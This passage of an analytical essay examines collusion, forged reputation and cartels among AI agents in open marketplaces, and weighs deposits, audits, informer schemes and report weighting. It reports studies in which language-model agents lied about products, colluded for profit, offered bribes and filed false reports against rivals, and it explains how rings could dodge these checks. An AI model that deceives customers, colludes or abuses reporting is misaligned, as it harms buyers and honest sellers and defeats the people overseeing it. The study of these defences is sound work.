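Changing the weights is more promising. Old endorsements stay on the ledger, so a scorer that learns to recognise a new kind of ring can discount the ring's past endorsements as well as its future ones. A ring that expected to lose its scores this way would try to make its money quickly. Honest sellers' scores would also change for reasons unrelated to their work, and no change of weights would identify a bribed outsider whose other dealings were all genuine.

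### Proof of payment

Xiong and colleagues recommend that every ERC-8004 rating refer to a transaction or task that others can verify. They also suggest weighting each rating by the amount paid. These measures would stop people from rating sellers they had never used.

It would be less effective against the ring of 51. If every member pays every other member one cent, each pays out 50 cents and receives 50 cents, so the payments themselves cost the ring nothing. If the members also cover the blockchain fees, at the 1.7-cent average used earlier for payments, the 2,550 payments add about $43. The ring then costs about $50 instead of $7, or just under a dollar per member. Larger payments would add more weight at no extra cost, because each member still receives as much as it pays.

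Proof of payment doesn't stop bribery either. The outsider can buy a real translation from B and post the receipt. B then secretly refunds the price along with the bribe.

### Random audits

Audits check the work itself, so they could expose a bad translator even if its endorsers looked independent. A checker might inspect the translations behind randomly chosen endorsements. In the bribery example, if an inspection always revealed a false endorsement, inspecting one endorsement in 40 would bring the chance of exposure to 2.5%. The established outsiders would then be too expensive for B to bribe, but ordinary buyers would still accept a bribe of less than a cent.

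Audits also make mistakes. When all nine of Kohli's models gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Suppose audits wrongly condemned honest endorsements at that rate, one endorsement in 40 was audited, and a single failed audit cost an established business its $20 of future profit. Each honest rating would then have an expected cost of about 4.5 cents, far too much for a one-cent translation, and most businesses would stop rating.

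The error rate for translations could be much lower, since Kohli deliberately included many questions that people disagree on. The market could also require several failed audits before acting, but B could then spread its bribes over more outsiders so that few failed more than once. The auditor could make test purchases, which would avoid blaming raters, but B could do good work for any customer it suspected of being an auditor.

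### Verified ownership

If every agent had to prove who owned it, nobody could easily pose as 51 firms. Iftekhar and colleagues suggest several kinds of proof for their supply-chain system, including company registration, checks by an independent organisation and certificates tied to hardware. They warn that one owner could still control several valid identities through subsidiaries. MagMell instead requires an existing member to vouch for each newcomer and risk some of its own reputation. No member can vouch for more than about five newcomers a year. Prost chose vouching over an entry fee to avoid excluding researchers with little money.

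Verification would make the larger scheme much harder, because its organisers would have to recruit 2,601 real participants instead of creating some of them. Colluders would also find it harder to return under new names. But a market that required verification would no longer be open in the sense used here, and a small importer's agent might have to wait for approval before it could rate a one-cent translation. The original 51 firms would all pass because they have different owners, and the four outsiders that B bribed would pass too.

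## Whether lost reputation deters colluders

Deterrence depends on how much colluders stand to lose as well as how much they gain, so a scoring rule can make forged reputation less rewarding and still leave it worth attempting. If a translation agent's profit from false endorsements falls from 100 cents to 39 under diversity weighting, but the agent risks losing only 8 cents, it will keep forging them.

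### A simple model

Let *G* be an agent's gain from colluding and *p* the chance of detection. A colluder that gets caught loses a reputation worth *V* in future profit, along with any deposit *S* that it put up as a guarantee of good behaviour. It may be able to start again under a new identity, at a cost of *W*, which includes the sales it misses while it rebuilds its record. The threat of being caught deters the agent if

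$$G \;\le\; p\,\big(\min(V,W)+S\big)$$

The formula uses the smaller of *V* and *W* because an agent that can replace its reputation for 40 cents loses only 40 cents, however valuable the old one was.

Suppose the translator would gain 100 cents by colluding, and the chance of detection is 0.2. Its reputation is worth 300 cents, but replacing it would cost only 40, and the translator has posted no deposit. Its expected loss is 0.2 × 40 = 8 cents, so collusion is profitable. The table changes one of these conditions at a time.

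| Change | Expected loss | Enough to deter? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 cents | No |
| Detection is certain | 40 cents | No |
| The translator can never get a new identity | 60 cents | No |
| The translator posts a deposit of 500 cents | 108 cents | Yes |

The smallest deposit that would deter colluders is 460 cents. Permanent identities would also be enough if the chance of detection rose to one in three.

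This simplification treats collusion as a single decision by an agent that cares only about money, keeps its gain if caught and can't affect its chance of being caught. It also ignores side payments, which let colluders share the risk. Suppose an established seller would gain 100 cents from a deal but expects to lose 108. It would refuse on its own, but it would accept if a partner with nothing to lose paid it another 10 cents. A coalition whose members can pay each other is deterred only if their combined expected loss is at least as large as their combined gain.

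### Which terms diversity weighting changes

Diversity weighting mainly lowers *G*. In the supply-chain simulation by Iftekhar and colleagues, the full scoring system cut the rise in colluders' scores by 61%. If profit fell in proportion, the translator's gain would drop from 100 cents to 39, which is still almost five times its expected loss. Diversity weighting would have to cut *G* by 92% to deter the translator on its own.

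Diversity weighting can also raise *W*. When a score only counts endorsements, a ring can quickly restore a member that returns under a new name by endorsing it again. A score that discounts the ring's endorsements prevents this quick recovery. But doubling *W* to 80 cents would raise the expected loss to only 16 cents, and honest newcomers would also find it harder to get started.

When the score rewards independence, an established seller with many unrelated customers has a more valuable reputation, so its *V* rises. But its endorsements of other sellers also become more valuable, so a ring will pay more for them, and the seller's *G* rises too.

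The weighting has no effect on *S*, and it raises *p* only if someone investigates the suspicious patterns it finds. Discounting a ring's endorsements is a weak punishment because it leaves the members roughly where they would have been without the forgery, minus the fees, so they have little reason not to try.

### Whether agents have a reputation to lose

Many agents have little to lose. Among the sellers on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median seller had earned 70 cents in total. A successful seller has more at stake, but this doesn't always make it more trustworthy.

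Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model a seller that can either serve its customers honestly for a fee or take their money and start again with a damaged reputation or a new name. A better score and a longer record both bring in more business. This raises the value of staying honest, but also the amount there is to steal. If reputations change slowly, starting over means a new identity, and the seller has posted no deposit, its temptation to steal grows with its reputation when

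$$\theta > \frac{f}{1-\delta}$$

Here θ is the share of its business that the seller could steal, *f* is the honest fee per unit of business, and δ is the discount factor.

In the paper's main numerical example, the seller earns six cents on each dollar of business and could steal 70 cents. If the discount factor δ is 0.9, earning six cents in every period is worth 60 cents today, which is less than the 70 cents, so each extra dollar of business makes theft more tempting. If δ is 0.95, the same earnings are worth $1.20, and a better reputation gives the seller more reason to stay honest.

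A deposit can restore deterrence. Gatta and colleagues consider one proportional to the seller's business, so that small sellers don't have to lock up as much as large ones. If δ is 0.9 and locking up the money costs the seller 3% of the deposit per period, their formula implies that a deposit of about 14% of each period's business is enough to stop the temptation to cheat from growing with reputation. In their numerical solutions, honesty became the best choice at every level of reputation once the deposit was large enough. But deposits also make honest business less profitable, which gives sellers less reason to invest in quality.

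The same model helps explain when sellers benefit from whitewashing, or returning under a new name. A seller that does this loses its whole record, when it could have kept its name and lost only part of its score. Whitewashing is therefore attractive only where newcomers can quickly win customers. If buyers send newcomers very little business, starting over is the harsher outcome, and a market would do well to force it on cheats.

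Distrusting newcomers prevents this, though it also hurts honest ones. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, cite a 2001 result by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick that, when anyone can enter freely, no arrangement works better than making all newcomers "pay their dues" before others trust them.

The seller in *Tempting the Agent* acts alone, and stealing always damages its position. A colluder might never get caught, so the threat of losing its reputation should deter it less.

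### Whether software can have a reputation at all

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek go further and argue that reputation is the wrong tool for governing AI agents. They list eight conditions that reputation depends on. The party being rated must persist over time, behave consistently, deal with others repeatedly and remember what happened. Others must be able to observe its conduct and learn from its punishment. Losing its reputation must harm it, and a new identity must be hard to get.

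People roughly meet these conditions because each person has one body, which lasts, feels pain and can't be copied. An agent built on a language model has parts such as the model, instructions, tools and memory, and its owner can change any of them. A new prompt can give it a different personality. Its memory can be separated from the model, so it may not learn from a punishment. Copying or replacing it costs almost nothing. Hu and colleagues compare rating such an agent to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, whose behaviour may vary greatly under the same name.

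This argument is less convincing about deterrence than about prediction. A company doesn't feel pain either, and it can replace its whole staff, but it still protects its reputation because a bad one drives customers away. An agent's owner has the same motive. If bad ratings reduce the owner's income, the owner can rewrite the agent's instructions or switch to another model, even if the agent remembers nothing.

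An owner can replace a good model with a cheaper one the day after earning a high score. The score then describes an agent that no longer exists, and the ledger may not record the change. An owner who expects to be exposed can also sell an ERC-8004 identity while its score is still high, so the buyer bears the loss of reputation.

### When agents notice the penalty

Even if the owner wants to protect a reputation, the agent may not connect lost sales with its own conduct. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language-model merchants that wrote their own product listings. Under competitive pressure, the merchants invented product features at rates of 63% to 80%, depending on the model, despite instructions to be honest.

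The researchers designed a reputation penalty that uses only customer complaints, since a platform usually can't check every claim. If *r* is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1 and *D* is its complaint rate, the penalty is

$$c\,(1+\lambda r)\,\max(0,\,D-\tau)$$

The number *c* sets the overall severity. The threshold τ, about 7.5% in the experiments, allows for satisfied customers who complain by mistake. The term with λ, which was about 3.6, makes the penalty 4.6 times as severe for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with none. This is meant to compensate for customers' reluctance to question a trusted seller. Yang and colleagues assumed the size of that reluctance rather than measuring it.

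The penalty protected buyers by reducing the sales of low-rated liars, whether or not the liars became more honest. To make merchants more honest, the researchers added a short note to a merchant's prompt whenever its score fell. The note reminded the merchant to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider what might have reduced them. Merchants then lied much less, and a placebo note with the same timing did not explain the improvement. They lied freely when the researchers held their reputations high. Just describing the reputation rule in the prompt didn't produce the same self-correcting reasoning.

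A market can therefore reduce a liar's sales without deterring it, and deterrence may require changing the agent itself. An open market can't insert notes into other people's prompts. The agents' owners could add them, and might want to if honesty increased sales, but nobody could force them to.

The study covered false product claims, not collusion. The penalty might still work against a ring that sells bad translations, because its customers would complain. But the ring could use spare wallets to complain about its rivals. The method for setting the threshold also requires nearly honest sellers to be the largest group, and this condition can fail when identities are easy to create.

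### Why a price cartel can keep its good name

Diversity weighting does nothing to stop four translators that do good work but fix their price at three cents, because the praise they get is honest. The cartel's gain stays the same, and the reputation system has almost no chance of detecting the price-fixing, since customers may not know that competition would lower the price.

Exposure might not hurt the cartel much either. If angry customers gave all four translators bad ratings, the ranking among the four would stay the same, and anyone who needed a translation would still have to use one of them. Members would lose business only if buyers could turn to a competent outsider.

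A good reputation system could even make the cartel more stable. Idowu and colleagues point out that transparency helps fight corruption but also lets firms monitor one another's prices. In 2016 the European Commission dealt with this problem in container shipping, where companies had been publicly announcing planned price rises. It made them stop publishing intentions they weren't bound to follow, but did not fine them.

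Lasting identities would help a cartel in a similar way, since a member could no longer secretly undercut the others under a second name. The others could also punish a cheat with bad reviews, and the more valuable its reputation, the more that threat would matter. Raising *W* to deter rings can therefore also discourage cartel members from cheating on one another.

Requiring a large deposit or dozens of unrelated endorsements from every new translator also makes it harder for competitors to enter and break up collusion. Idowu and colleagues describe the French mobile market before 2012, when three operators avoided offering cheap plans that would have taken customers from their expensive ones. The arrangement collapsed when a fourth operator, Free Mobile, entered, and all three launched low-cost brands to compete.

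Sealed bids, which only the buyer sees, would make it easier for a translator to cheat on the cartel, because the other members wouldn't immediately see that it had undercut them. The payment records, which make reputation expensive to forge, would still reveal the discount later. The market could hide those records too, but outsiders could then no longer use them to calculate reputation scores such as Anduin's.

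### Deposits and paid informers

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Secret*, propose paying colluders to betray one another. Every agent locks up a deposit when it joins. A member of a coalition can report the others anonymously, but must add a second deposit to show it is serious. A manager then watches whether the accused agents do what the report predicted. The informer receives the other members' deposits if they do, and loses its own if they don't. Only the first valid report earns a reward, and only if it arrives before the collusion does any damage.

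This greatly reduces the deposit needed. If a coalition has *n* members, each with a deposit of *S*, informing pays at least as well as colluding when

$$(n-1)\,S \ge G$$

In the translator example, where each member gains 100 cents, deterring a pair of colluders would take deposits of 100 cents each. A group of five would take 25 cents each, and the ring of 51 described earlier would take two cents each. Without informers, the deposit had to be 460 cents. Large coalitions are the easiest to break because a member who reports the others can win more deposits.

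The researchers tested the idea with ten simulated agents that competed for tasks worth 100 points each. With no deposit, every model colluded every time. At their most predictable settings, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped colluding once the deposit reached 1,000 points, and DeepSeek-V3.2 stopped at 2,000. When the researchers made the models' choices more random, collusion fell close to zero for every model only with a deposit of 3,000 to 4,000 points.

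Removing parts of the scheme weakened it. With a deposit of 1,000, DeepSeek colluded 63% of the time under the full scheme and 85% without anonymity. With a deposit of 500, GPT-5.4's rate rose from 53% to 67% when informers received no reward. Without a reward, DeepSeek still colluded 53% of the time at a deposit of 4,000.

The models seem to have been more cautious than the theory requires. Liu and colleagues also derive the deposit needed in the worst case, where the colluders take every task. With the simulation's 1,000 tasks, a deposit of 2,000 would be enough only if each task brought a profit of four points or less, but tasks paid 100 before costs. The threat discouraged these models, but deterring an agent that calculated its profits more carefully might take a larger deposit.

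A small physical test gave similar results. Two robot arms competed to pick up blocks while a robot car, also run by a language model, moved around them. Without the scheme, one arm offered the car a share of its profit for blocking the other arm, and the car tried to auction its help. With the scheme, the agents said they would not collude, and some offered to report others.

Human cartels provide stronger evidence that such a scheme can work. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for fixing prices. According to Idowu and colleagues, the manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it revealed the cartel. But MAN had a permanent legal identity and reported to an authority that could investigate and collect fines.

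The scheme of Liu and colleagues assumes an honest manager that knows every participant and can verify a report. An open market may have no such manager. The scheme also assumes that the colluders have different owners. It works poorly against tacit collusion, because two agents that merely match each other's prices have no secret plan to reveal.

Anonymity also protects informers less in small coalitions. The scheme uses a type of digital signature that hides the informer among all the registered agents, ten in the simulation. But if only two agents knew about a deal and one reported it, the other will know who did. Colluders who had made each other post private deposits could then use them to punish the informer.

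A ring could also stage a report against itself. One member would report the others, collect their deposits and give the money back, so the group would lose nothing. But any other member could secretly report first and keep the money. Giving the informer only part of the confiscated deposits would guarantee that the ring lost money. Idowu and colleagues note that in US financial regulation, paying informers a share of the fines seems to have substantially increased the number of useful tips.

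### When informers lie

Competitors already have a reason to accuse each other falsely, and any reward for accusations gives them another. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) describes simulations of three settings in which agents competed for social media attention, chatbot users or fish from a shared lake. Half the agents were bad actors. Some were told to win no matter what, and others ran on a model the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code. Agents could report one another for breaking the rules.

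When every report led to removal, the specially trained agents filed many false reports against rivals in the social media and chatbot settings. Good agents were removed there almost as quickly as bad ones, although nobody had taught the bad agents to abuse the system. In the fishing setting, their reports were mostly accurate, perhaps because an agent that overfished harmed everyone else.

The researchers then tried giving less weight to reports from unreliable agents. If *v* of an agent's past reports proved valid and *f* proved false, its reliability is

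$$\frac{2+v}{3+v+f}$$

An agent with no history starts at two-thirds. The formula's weakness is that an agent can offset false reports with true ones. After five of each, its reliability is still 0.54. A stricter version makes each false report count for more than the last by replacing *f* with *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*). With *k* = 3, the same agent's reliability would be 0.13.

The table shows how well each rule removed bad agents while sparing good ones. A score of 1 means the rule did no better than removing agents at random. The first three columns of results cover the specially trained bad agents, and the last gives the lowest score across all 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent.

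| Rule | Social media | Chatbots | Fishing | Lowest of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every reported agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Check each report before removal | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Check, and remove agents that report falsely | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| Weight reports by reliability | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| Weight by reliability, with growing penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

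Removing false reporters sometimes worked extremely well, but it also punished good agents for honest mistakes. The rule with growing penalties was the most dependable, ranking first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations.

These results depend on a fixed population. Reports against an agent triggered a check once its accusers' combined reliability reached two-thirds, and newcomers started with enough reliability to trigger one alone. In an open market, an agent that had ruined its reliability could return with a new address and force another check. Starting newcomers at a lower reliability would prevent this, but a customer reporting fraud for the first time might then be ignored.

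Ye and Steinhardt also relied on a language model to check reports and on a platform that could remove agents. The model could usually identify a rule violation from the text of a misleading post. Telling a forged endorsement from a sincere one would be harder, because the words may be identical. The researchers saw a few bad agents try to recruit others to file reports, but they did not test an organised ring that built up its reliability with accurate reports about outsiders before lying about a rival.

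### Rules with outside enforcement

Hu and colleagues would rather constrain agents before they act than rate them afterwards. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Chica and co-authors built such a constraint into programs that learned by trial and error to set prices for competing platforms. Without it, the programs reliably learned to collude. The researchers then penalized programs for charging more than the market average, and as they increased the penalty, collusion fell almost to zero.

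The penalty probably worked by punishing the first seller to raise prices. It would do less against a cartel that had already formed, because if every translator charges three cents, nobody is above the average. The penalty was also part of the programs' learning process. No one in an open market can edit how a rival's agent learns, so an outside enforcer would have to fine or exclude the seller instead.

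Idowu and colleagues suggest several levels of exclusion, from restricting an agent to low-value deals to banning it permanently. An owner could relaunch a banned agent with a tiny change, so the ban would have to apply to the owner, and the market would have to know who the owner was.

Private marketplaces could supply some of this enforcement while leaving the underlying network open. A directory of ERC-8004 agents could require sellers to post deposits and prove their ownership before it listed them, and could delist those it caught colluding. Delisting would be a serious threat if most buyers used that directory. Sellers that refused its terms could still register on the blockchain and trade elsewhere, but the directory would control which sellers its own customers saw, and could favour some and keep new ones out.
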